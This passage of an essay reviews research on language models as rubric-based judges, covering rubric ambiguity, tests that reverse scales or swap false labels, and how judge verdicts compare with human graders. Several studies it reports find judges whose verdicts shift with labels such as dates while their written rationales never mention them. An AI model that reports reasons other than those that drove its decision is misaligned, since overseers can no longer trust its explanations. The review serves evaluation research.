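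For a judge with a detailed rubric, the full argument has four premises:

1. The standard is written down. For this to be true, the text has to settle the verdict, so that competent readers who apply the same criterion to the same answer agree.
2. The judge applies what is written. Its verdicts have to depend on the criteria, and not on formatting, length or a general impression.
3. The judge's stated reasons are its operative reasons. If the rationale blames the date, correcting the date has to change the verdict.
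4. The instrument stays the same. The model, the prompt, the settings and the program that reads the verdicts all have to stay fixed, or someone has to test the judge again after every change.

If all four are true, anyone who reads the rubric and the rationales knows why an answer got its grade and can predict how the judge will grade the next one, which no human rating system makes possible.

The premises can fail separately. A judge might apply every criterion correctly but misreport its reasons, or report them accurately but grade differently next month. There is already reason to doubt the last three premises. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a judge's overall verdict its rubric explains and found that some remained unexplained. Rao and Callison-Burch call their own judges' explanations "post-hoc rationalizations". Sunkavalli found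 that new model versions graded more strictly or leniently than old ones. The first premise looks the safest, since anyone can read the rubric.

### How much of the standard is in the text

The tenant rubric asks for "a concrete step to take if the deadline passes". If an answer says "contact the landlord", one reader might pass it because the tenant can do that today, while another might fail it because the tenant still doesn't know what to ask for, or how. Both readings are correct. Whoever wrote the rubric could add that the step must say what to send, but someone would still have to decide whether a text message counts.

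Model judges disagree in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade research reports from three AI systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria written by experienced AI researchers. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but only 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth. As a result, Claude gave reports from OpenAI's system 62% of the available points and Gemini gave them 77%, although both judges ranked the three systems in the same order.

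Some of these disagreements may simply be mistakes by one judge, which would count against the second premise, not the first. But the disagreements are concentrated in critical analysis, as one would expect if the wording left room for interpretation.

The rest of the standard comes from the model's training. Sunkavalli's twelve judges received the same Portuguese rubric and the same essays, yet their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, so the rubric can't explain the gap. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) tested the effect of training more directly by comparing models trained to have different characters. The judge's character shifted the scores it gave to identical stories.

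Companies that host models rarely publish enough about training for an auditor to work out what grading standard a model has learned. An auditor can download an open-weight model to ensure that the version doesn't change, but nobody can read a grading standard from billions of parameters.

Human raters also rely on more than written instructions. In Sunkavalli's English essays, two trained raters differed in average strictness by about 1% of the score range, while the strictest and most lenient models were 15–33% apart. A range across eleven models will naturally be wider than the gap between two people, but after Sunkavalli adjusted for this, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much. The models worked from guides condensed from the official scoring materials. The raters had also been trained, which probably gave them a shared sense of what each score meant that the guides didn't convey.

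Developers can move some of this unwritten knowledge into the prompt. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* tells them to collect human verdicts and revise the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently match. In an example from *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a person rejects "Experiencing the prehistoric era" as the motto of a children's brand meant to sound loud and fun, with the written reason that it is too formal for kids. A developer can turn that reason into a rule that others can read and dispute, but the next motto may fail for a reason nobody has written down yet.

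The first premise is true only in a limited sense, because the rubric records what its author asked for but doesn't fully determine the grades. A model judge's advantage over a human rater, who can use the same rubric, is that an auditor can easily rerun the grading and change one feature at a time to find out what standard the model applies in practice.

### Proposals for documenting judges

Several groups want researchers to publish the results of such tests along with a judge's scores. For judges that compare two answers, Usami and colleagues propose a "judge datasheet" modelled on the specifications of a measuring instrument. It begins with "dark current", named after the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. To measure it, the tester gives the judge two identical answers, or two blank ones, and treats any preference as an error.

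Next come pairs of answers that meet the same requirements in different words. The judge sees each pair in both orders and should declare a tie each time. If it picks the same answer twice, it is responding to the wording. If it picks whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, it is responding to position. The overall rate of false preferences, $F$, is then

$$F = S + P + \tfrac{1}{2}O$$

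where $S$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer both times, $P$ is the share in which it picks the same position both times, and $O$ is the share in which it declares a tie in one order only. The last term counts half because only one of the two verdicts is wrong. A judge that always picks the first answer has $F = 1$ and $S = 0$, so its preferences reveal nothing about the answers.

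The datasheet also reports how large a real difference must be for the judge to detect it. For each task, the researchers wrote answers containing from none to all five of the required elements and recorded how often the judge preferred the more complete one. They also tested a stricter instruction about ties, which stopped Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, from preferring one of two equally good answers but made it miss many cases in which one answer had a single extra element.

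The same trade-off appeared in a test of that model on 102 benchmark tasks, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Under a neutral instruction, the model chose the benchmark's preferred answer 168 times, chose the other answer 35 times and declared one tie. Under the strict instruction, wrong choices fell to 16, but ties rose to 67 and correct choices fell to 120. Which instruction is better depends on whether a wrong choice is worse than a missed difference, and a single accuracy figure would hide that decision.

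A good datasheet for one set of tasks may be of little use for another. In a larger test with a newer Qwen model, the strict instruction led to the preferred answer in 80% of verdicts overall but in only 38% of those on tasks that required following precise instructions.

Google's guidance from October 2026 recommends that teams grade the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary, according to the trade-press report *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). It also recommends comparing the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and using several judges, with a separate evaluator for each criterion and at least two different models.

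Only comparing a judge's grades with experts' grades can show that the judge applies the intended standard. Google reasonably treats large swings between repeated grades as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous, but stable grades don't prove that the rubric is clear. Two models can each give stable grades while interpreting a criterion differently. They can also agree because they make the same mistake.

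The *LLJ Cards* proposed by Chehbouni and colleagues address what these measurements leave out, through 45 questions about an evaluation's purpose, its criteria, the judge and how the judge was tested. Some cover facts an auditor needs to repeat the work, such as the model version, the date of access and whether the code is public. Others cover what the criteria miss, whose values they embed and what harm a wrong result could cause. The people who chose the rubric have to answer this second group, because rerunning the judge won't.

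## Whether judges follow the rubric and state their real reasons

A judge might fail the tenant answer on the deadline and write, "The answer gives 3 April, which is a day late." The wrong date may be the real reason. But the judge might have failed any answer this short and informal, and used the date only as a justification.

An auditor needs to test both whether the verdict depends on the written criterion and whether the rationale includes the factors that influenced the verdict. A judge can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a judge that marked an answer down for informality, which the rubric didn't cover, and wrote that in its rationale would be breaking the rubric but reporting its reasons accurately.

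An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the decision, and plausible if it convinces the reader. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of AI in clinical decisions, credits this distinction to the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg. The tenant rationale is plausible because the date is wrong. The argument for rubric judges depends on such rationales also being faithful. An auditor can test whether this one is by correcting the date and regrading the answer.

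### Reversing the numbers on the scale

The numbers in a rubric are only labels for its levels, so reversing a scale on which 5 means "excellent" and 1 means "very poor" doesn't change the standard. A judge that follows the descriptions should choose the same level as before and give its new number.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven judges: four open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120B and two sizes of Qwen3.5) and three that OpenAI hosts (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4). They reversed the rubric's score numbers but left the criteria unchanged. They then converted the resulting scores back to the normal scale, which on a five-point scale means subtracting each score from 6, and counted how often these exactly matched the scores given under the normal numbering.

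Some mismatches would have occurred anyway, because these judges don't fully repeat their own scores even at the setting that minimizes randomness. The researchers therefore also ran the normal rubric twice and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the agreement between the two normal runs and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the agreement between a normal run and the reversed one. The subtraction matters a great deal. On a set of summaries, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 looked equally robust, with 80.8% and 81.9% agreement after the reversal. But Gemma had repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversing the scale thus cost Gemma about 17 points of agreement and GPT-5.4 about 4.

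| Dataset | What the judges scored | Smallest loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1,600 summaries, from 1 to 5 | 2.7 (Qwen3.5 27B) | 24.9 (GPT-4o mini) |
| BiGGen-Bench | 2,780 responses, each with its own rubric | 0.8 (GPT-5 mini) | 24.2 (GPT-4o mini) |
| MT-Bench | 960 responses, from 1 to 10 | 6.7 (GPT-5 mini) | 33.3 (Gemma 4) |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs with one correct answer each | 0.0 (GPT-5.4) | 16.1 (GPT-4o mini) |
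| RewardBench | 800 pairs, for helpfulness and safety | 1.7 (GPT-5.4) | 22.2 (Gemma 4) |

Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 30 of them by more than 2 points. The MT-Bench losses aren't comparable with the others, because exact matches are harder on a ten-point scale.

So a digit's familiar meaning has some influence apart from the meaning the rubric gives it. It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary grading, since hardly anyone uses 1 for the best grade in practice. Counting exact matches treats a one-point error the same as a complete reversal, and some of the errors may be clerical, where the judge rates an answer "excellent" but outputs the more familiar 5. The test covered only numerical scales, so it doesn't show whether pass-or-fail criteria have a similar problem.

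On the summaries, six of the seven judges lost the least agreement on factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source document, and the most on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the digits more when they have no outside text to check. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why safety, whose criteria were fairly explicit, was among the most affected qualities on BiGGen-Bench.

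One remedy is to grade in both directions and average the scores. This improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though usually only slightly. Most of the benefit may come from averaging two gradings of any kind. The researchers compared this mixed average with an average of two normal gradings and an average of two reversed ones in 20 settings, and it never clearly beat both.

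### Reversing the criterion or the answer

A judge should change its verdict when the meaning of a criterion changes, but not when only the numbering does. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether verdicts change with meaning on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. They had one small model reverse the criteria and another, Qwen2.5-7B, apply both versions to the same answers. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. When they kept the criterion and reversed the answer instead, the verdict flipped in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

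These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If "names the correct deadline" is reversed to "names a wrong deadline", an answer with no deadline fails both versions, and the judge is right not to change its verdict. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers reviewed them by hand, errors of this kind are easy to miss. Qwen2.5-7B is also much weaker than the judges that most benchmarks use today.

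*A Judge Should Know What Changed* offers better evidence, because three people independently assessed whether each edit altered the claim. The best of its seven model judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the edits that altered the claim. On average, the seven detected a stronger quantifier (such as "some" changed to "all") 45% of the time and a deleted hedge 21% of the time. A judge using a rubric that covers overstated evidence may therefore give stable verdicts but often miss the overstatement.

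### False labels and missing explanations

None of these tests looked at the judge's reasons. To do that, a researcher needs a feature that changes verdicts and is easy to recognize if the judge mentions it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used false labels with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and more kinds of label.

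The researchers took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations of factual questions, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Below each pair they added two invented labels, for example one dating the first answer to 2025 and one dating the second to 1950. The judge had to choose the better answer and briefly explain its choice. Then the researchers swapped only the labels and asked again. Other labels described the author as a human, an expert or a language model; educated or uneducated; old or young; male or female; and Black or white.

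The experiment's verdict shift rate is the change in how often the judge picks the first answer when the labels are swapped. Its cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label. On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when its label was 2025 and 42% of the time when its label was 1950, a shift of 30 points, but none of its rationales mentioned the date.

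The shift is a net figure, so verdicts that moved in opposite directions cancel out. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed, and possibly more. For the stories, the results were as follows, with shifts in percentage points:

| Judge | 2025 over 1950: shift | Mentioned | Human over language model: shift | Mentioned | Educated over uneducated: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
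| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

With 100 pairs per test, some of the smallest shifts may be chance, but the large ones can't be.

When judging factual answers, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date more often than the other judges did, in 46% and 57% of their rationales, but the date still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. Both models almost stopped mentioning dates when they judged stories, so a judge that discloses a factor in one task may not disclose it in the next.

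Race labels produced the opposite mismatch. Qwen mentioned them in 46% of its rationales for factual answers and Gemma in 25%, but the verdicts shifted by 3 points for Qwen and not at all for Gemma. An auditor who searched the rationales for bias would have flagged race, which had almost no net effect on these verdicts, and missed the date's large effect on GPT-4o's verdicts.

A faithful rationale would mention a label that influenced the verdict, even if the label was a good reason to prefer one answer. Some of these labels may be relevant, since a medical explanation from 1950 may well be out of date and an expert's answer is more likely to be correct. GPT-4o favoured "expert" over "unknown source" by 18 points on factual questions, which isn't obviously unreasonable. It is harder to see why a story's supposed age should matter, but that label moved Claude 3 Haiku by 71 points.

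A fairer objection is that a faithful judge has to mention the label only when the label made a difference. For GPT-4o on the factual questions, this would be about 30% of cases or somewhat more, so its score of 0% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. The prompt also asked for a brief reason and told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, so the judge had little encouragement to discuss dates.

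Deciding whether a rationale mentions a factor takes some judgment. For example, "more up to date" might refer to the label or to the content. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for unmentioned factors in model decisions about loans, university admissions and hiring, two people checked 100 such classifications on a scale from "clearly verbalized" to "clearly not verbalized". Borderline cases could change a rate of 46%, but they are unlikely to explain so many rates of zero.

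### Newer judges, and people

All six judges are old by the standards of late 2026. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff ran similar tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) on five models from that year: two versions of Claude (Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), Qwen3.8 27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison. Like Kim and colleagues, they subtracted the changes that occur when a judge sees the same prompt again.

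The new judges show less of several well-known biases. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 of their verdicts in 100, compared with 21 and 37 for the two old judges. None of the new judges showed a clear bias towards an answer described as coming from a famous model or as the one most people preferred. But they still reacted to emotional tone and citations, and they penalized padding even in the better answer. Averaged over all twelve tests, the new judges reacted wrongly to 8.6 to 11.3 more prompts in 100 than expected by chance. GPT-4o's figure was 8.7, so the newer models have different biases but are not clearly less biased overall.

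Some of these reactions may be justified. The citations were invented and sometimes implausible, so it was reasonable to distrust them. An emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear.

Recent models still change their scores in response to a simpler label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. The average was about 4.9 when the prompt described a set as the judge's own selection and 4.5 when it attributed the same set to another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, regardless of who had actually made the selection.

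Both studies are about verdicts and scores. The acknowledgment rates come from the older models, so it is unknown whether a current judge would mention a label that influenced it. Newer models may mention such labels more often, but their better verdicts on some tests aren't evidence that they do.

Labels can affect people's ratings too. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of online comments from 1 to 5. Comments with a logical fallacy averaged 3.35 when attributed to a human, 2.53 when attributed to an AI, and 2.40 with no label. Each person saw only one kind of label, so these averages compare different groups of people. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much the same ratings under every label.

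### When the explanation changes but the verdict doesn't

A label might also affect the rationale without affecting the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, designed a set of conditions to separate the two. In most of their tests, a judge compared two paraphrased summaries that the same model had written, so there was little real difference to find. The judge saw them under five conditions:

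- Blind: no labels.
- True: correct labels for the source of each summary, either a language model or an older kind of summarizing program.
- Flipped: the same labels, exchanged.
- Placebo: an official-looking badge that carries no information.
- Reveal-after: flipped labels first, then the true ones.

The text stays fixed, so any systematic difference from the blind condition must come from the labels. The design is sound, and it is more informative than a simple swap because the placebo shows whether any impressive label would have the same effect. The judges were five small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

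The clearest result comes from the reveal-after condition, where judges given an ordinary prompt changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases once they saw the true labels. Some other results are harder to interpret. True labels moved verdicts in the direction the researchers expected, but flipped labels hardly moved them the other way, which is odd if the judges were simply following the labels.

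The evidence about rationales is weaker than Tapwal and colleagues suggest. They report that explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same, and that some leaned towards the label. They measured this lean by checking whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Mistral-7B had the highest score, about 0.43, where 1 means that every explanation was closer to the favoured label and 0 that none was. A score below one half is weak evidence that the label pulled the explanations towards it. They also give no confidence intervals.

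In the proposed remedy, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, and the scores determine the verdict. This reduced the share of verdicts that changed after the reveal to between 5% and 22%. Part of the improvement came from ties, which the judges declared in 82% to 94% of blind comparisons under this method and almost never with the ordinary prompt. A tie is usually the right verdict for two paraphrases of the same summary.

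Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, without locking the evidence first, didn't help. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the judge changed its verdict about as often after the reveal, and padding one summary won it slightly more votes. Naming the criteria seems to give a judge more ways to justify a preference, unless it must also produce evidence for each one.

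### Reading rationales or regrading answers

An auditor who read all 200 of GPT-4o's rationales for the dated factual answers would have found no sign that dates mattered, but exchanging the labels and counting the verdicts revealed a 30-point shift. Regrading answers after changing one feature is useful because it can reveal influences that the judge doesn't report in its rationales.

Regrading is also limited, because the auditor has to think of a feature before testing it, and nobody can test every one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a broader objection, that tests of this kind are unreliable for language models. Deleting part of a text can make it unnatural and provoke strange behaviour, and a model may ignore the input and answer from prior knowledge. Unnatural text is a serious problem for tests that delete words, but much less so for a label swap, which leaves the sentences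 unchanged. As the paper acknowledges, ignoring the input can also count as evidence of unfaithfulness, since a judge that credits a passage it never used has misreported its reasons.

A verdict that stays the same after an edit is harder to interpret than one that changes. Suppose a judge gives the tenant answer a low overall grade, and its rationale cites the wrong date in the answer. The auditor corrects the date, but the grade doesn't change. The rationale may have been false, or a second fault may have been enough to keep the grade low. Grading each criterion separately avoids most of this ambiguity, because fewer features can affect each verdict.

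### Checking the reason against the answer

A good reply to these concerns is that a rationale doesn't need to be faithful to be useful, because it points the reader to evidence. If the rubric requires 2 April and the answer gives 3 April, the answer fails, however the judge reached its verdict. Readers can check a mathematical proof in the same way, without knowing what inspired it.

This seems right for narrow criteria. A student or developer who disputes one grade mostly wants to know whether it is correct, and a reason they can verify is enough to show that.

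The reply is much weaker for comparisons and general impressions. In *The Silent Judge*, the rationales praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. When GPT-4o changed its verdict after the label swap, it praised first one answer and then the other. Both sets of compliments may have been true, so a reader could have checked either rationale and found nothing wrong. The date had affected how much the judge valued each answer's strengths, and checking individual statements cannot reveal that.

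A true reason can also be incomplete. A judge that fails short answers for a wrong date but overlooks the same mistake in long ones can give an accurate reason for every failing grade. The unfairness shows up only when someone compares grades across many answers, or lengthens one answer and has the judge grade it again.

A good explanation can also mislead the person or model checking a judge's verdict. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images and found that an ordinary plausible explanation shifted their judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Those explanations supported the answers under review, not another judge's verdict, but the risk is similar. It is safer for the checker to grade the answer before reading the rationale. This takes a few seconds when the rationale is about a date, but for one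 such as "the analysis lacks depth", the checker has to read and grade the whole report.

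## What agreement with human raters shows

A judge's rationales may not reflect how it reached its verdicts, so it makes sense to compare the verdicts themselves with human grades. Researchers who do this often find that the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This is weaker evidence for replacing human raters than they often take it to be, because an agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge is more likely to pass bad answers or fail good ones, and matching people who often disagree is a low standard.

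### Errors that lean one way

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested models on South Korean fire-safety law. They took questions from a government petition portal and used the National Fire Agency's official replies as reference answers. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked each model answer correct or incorrect and gave no reasons. To check it, two of the researchers independently graded answers that GPT-4o itself had written. They agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.88. The table compares the judge's verdicts with the human grades, as percentages of all the answers:

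| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers, with a respectable kappa of 0.74. But GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% by the judge's grades and 72.0% by the human grades. The gap is large because more than nine in ten of the judge's errors were correct answers marked wrong, so few were offset by errors in the other direction.

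The cause was partly the reference answers. The agency's replies were often brief, and the judge tended to fail answers that gave more detail than the reply did. This bias would probably lower scores most for models that write detailed answers, so it could change how the models rank.

Two judges can have the same agreement rate but different biases. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three attorneys and three judge models apply rubrics to 45 model-written answers to US legal research questions. The grading required 341 separate decisions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each matched the attorneys' majority verdict 87.4% of the time. The attorneys' majority passed 67.7% of the criteria, while GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% and Gemini passed 61.0%.

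Gemini had a slightly higher kappa, but the researchers chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were more balanced. That choice seems right for their benchmark, which uses all-pass grading with about nine criteria per question, so one-sided errors add up quickly.

### What an agreement rate guarantees

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how large the bias can be for a given agreement rate. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a share $a$ of all answers and wrongly fails a share $c$. Its agreement rate $r$ and its bias are then

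$$r = 1 - (a + c), \qquad \text{bias} = a - c$$

The bias can reach $1 - r$ in either direction if every error goes the same way. In the fire-safety table, $1 - r$ is 11.7 points and the bias is −9.9, close to the worst possible. The model's true score can put this limit out of reach, because a judge can't wrongly pass 15% of the answers if only 10% are bad.

Comparing two models doubles the possible error, because the judge may underrate the better one and overrate the worse one. If the judge agrees with people at rate $r$ on each model's answers, the ranking is certain to be right only when the true scores differ by more than $2(1 - r)$. At 85% agreement, the figure that made judges popular in 2023, that is 30 points. If one model gives good answers 70% of the time and another 45%, such a judge could still score them at 55% and 60%, which reverses the order. To be certain of ranking models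 two points apart correctly, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on both.

This is a worst case. A judge that is strict with one model will often be strict with the next, and a bias that affects both equally cancels out when they are compared. But the agreement rate gives no reason to expect this, and judges' biases do distort rankings in practice. In one of Dorner and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The key was 79% accurate, but it put the ten leading models badly out of order because their true scores were so close that small biases could reorder them.

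Researchers can estimate a judge's bias from a sample of human grades and subtract it. But Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, this correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

### When judges agree with each other

Several judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement is not a safe substitute for human grades. *Agreement Without Alignment* includes an example involving a medical criterion that passes a response only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, from different companies, both passed a test response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the response failed the criterion, but then returned "met".

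The paper's main experiment tested whether researchers can use disagreements among judges to repair a rubric without new human labels. The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An editor model split each rubric into smaller criteria, and the judges applied them to a practice set. The editor then read the disputed answers and the judges' reasons, and rewrote the criteria that had caused the most disagreement, up to half of each rubric.

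As a control, the editor also rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen criteria from the rest of the rubric. Adding examples or context to almost any criterion can raise agreement, so a gain from the targeted edits would not by itself have shown that the targeting mattered. The evaluation took 129,770 requests, including those for other versions of the rubrics and repeated runs.

| Dataset | Agreement measured | Original rubric | Disputed criteria rewritten | Random criteria rewritten |
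|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | Among judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| | With experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench (medical replies) | Among judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| | With doctors | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR (chat replies) | Among judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| | With annotators | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. It resembles kappa but also works for more than two raters. The human measures differ between datasets, so figures are comparable only within a row.

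On SummEval, rewriting the disputed criteria clearly increased agreement among the judges, while rewriting random ones did not. The judges' agreement with the experts hardly changed. The confidence interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, which allows for a small gain but not one as large as the rise in consensus. On the other two datasets, no change met the standard that the researchers had set in advance. HealthBench was a weak test because the edits affected criteria for only 15% of its items. On all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly more with people after the random edits than after the targeted ones, though each of these differences could be due to chance.

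The most likely explanation is that the editor could see that the judges interpreted a criterion in two ways, but not which interpretation the human raters had used. Suppose judges disagree about whether "contact the landlord" counts as a concrete step for the tenant. If the editor added that any specific action counts, every judge would pass the answer. But if the human raters wanted the answer to tell the tenant what to send, the judges would now agree with each other and not with the raters. The paper sensibly recommends using disagreements among judges to find unclear criteria, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria mean.

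One weakness of the experiment is that the editor was Claude Opus 5.5 and three of the five judges were also Claude models, which may interpret another Claude model's wording in similar ways. A more varied panel might have agreed less.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found a similar gap between judges and people without editing any rubrics. They used 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each with scores from three people and five models, and calculated the average correlation between pairs of raters:

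| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

For the first two qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as the people did, but the two groups agreed on different things. Adding more judges wouldn't close this gap, because averaging their scores brings out what the judges have in common. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which depends on whether the answer meets requirements that a rater can check.

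The exact figures may not apply to today's judges, since the five models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Models generally have less training text in these languages than in English. A larger group of judges chose the better of two answers on a second dataset of health advice in three of the languages. The kappa was 0.445 among the judges and 0.128 between the judges and people.

### Deleting the criteria that judges dispute

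One study did raise agreement with people by using only the judges' consensus. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, deleted disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. They gave each criterion the score

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of answers the judges graded on that criterion, and $n_{\text{agree}}$ is the number on which they were unanimous. The strictest version kept only criteria that scored at least 0.80. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on 9 of 10 answers scores 0.83 and stays, while one with 8 of 10 scores 0.75 and goes. On JudgmentBench, the legal benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, this raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

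The gain is real, but deleting the hardest criteria makes a test easier for the judges, so it doesn't mean that they got better at grading. The paper doesn't give the number of criteria left on JudgmentBench. On two sets of financial tasks, the same filter removed 338 of 624 criteria and 114 of 195.

The filter may remove the most valuable part of a rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges disagreed more about critical analysis than about listing items, so a filter based on consensus would tend to keep criteria such as "cites the statute" and delete ones such as "explains why the statute applies".

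Consensus among judges also poorly predicted which criteria judges and people would agree on. On JudgmentBench, the correlation between a criterion's consensus score and its agreement with human labels was 0.127. The correlations were much higher on the financial tasks, at 0.589 and 0.558, but the reference labels there came from another model instead of people.

The judges on JudgmentBench also shared a bias toward passing verdicts, which they gave 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for people. Comparing the judges only with each other could not have revealed this bias.

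The two studies are compatible. Rewriting a disputed criterion without human labels means guessing what people meant by it. Deleting the criterion avoids guessing, but the benchmark no longer measures what the criterion was meant to measure.

### When doctors and lawyers disagree

All these comparisons use human grades as the standard, but experts often disagree about the same answer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 pass-or-fail grades from 186 doctors. Each case paired a model's reply in a health conversation with one criterion, and nearly all had exactly two graders. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Since 77% of the grades were passes, the doctors would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, which implies a kappa of a little under 0.4.

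The researchers divided the variance in the grades by source. Differences in how lenient the doctors generally were accounted for only 2.4% of it, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

The 81.8% includes ordinary differences between good and bad replies as well as disagreement between graders, because the statistical model had no term for the reply itself. A rough calculation separates the two. For pass-or-fail grades, the variance within a case is half the probability that two graders disagree, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about the same case accounts for around 60% of the total. The rest of the 81.8%, more than 20 percentage points, reflects real differences between cases.

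Selecting doctors more carefully would not reduce disagreement much. When the researchers removed the grades of seven unusually strict or lenient doctors, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Doctors also disagreed about as often within their specialty as outside it, although the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each doctor received.

Missing information made a clearer difference. A separate group of doctors had labelled whether anything was uncertain in some of the conversations. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or written something ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. This is encouraging because a benchmark's author can add missing context but can't resolve an open medical question.

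It would be a partial remedy at best, since these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from doctors disagreeing with themselves, but the study couldn't measure this because nobody graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists re-examined biopsies they had once classified as atypical, a borderline category, and reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

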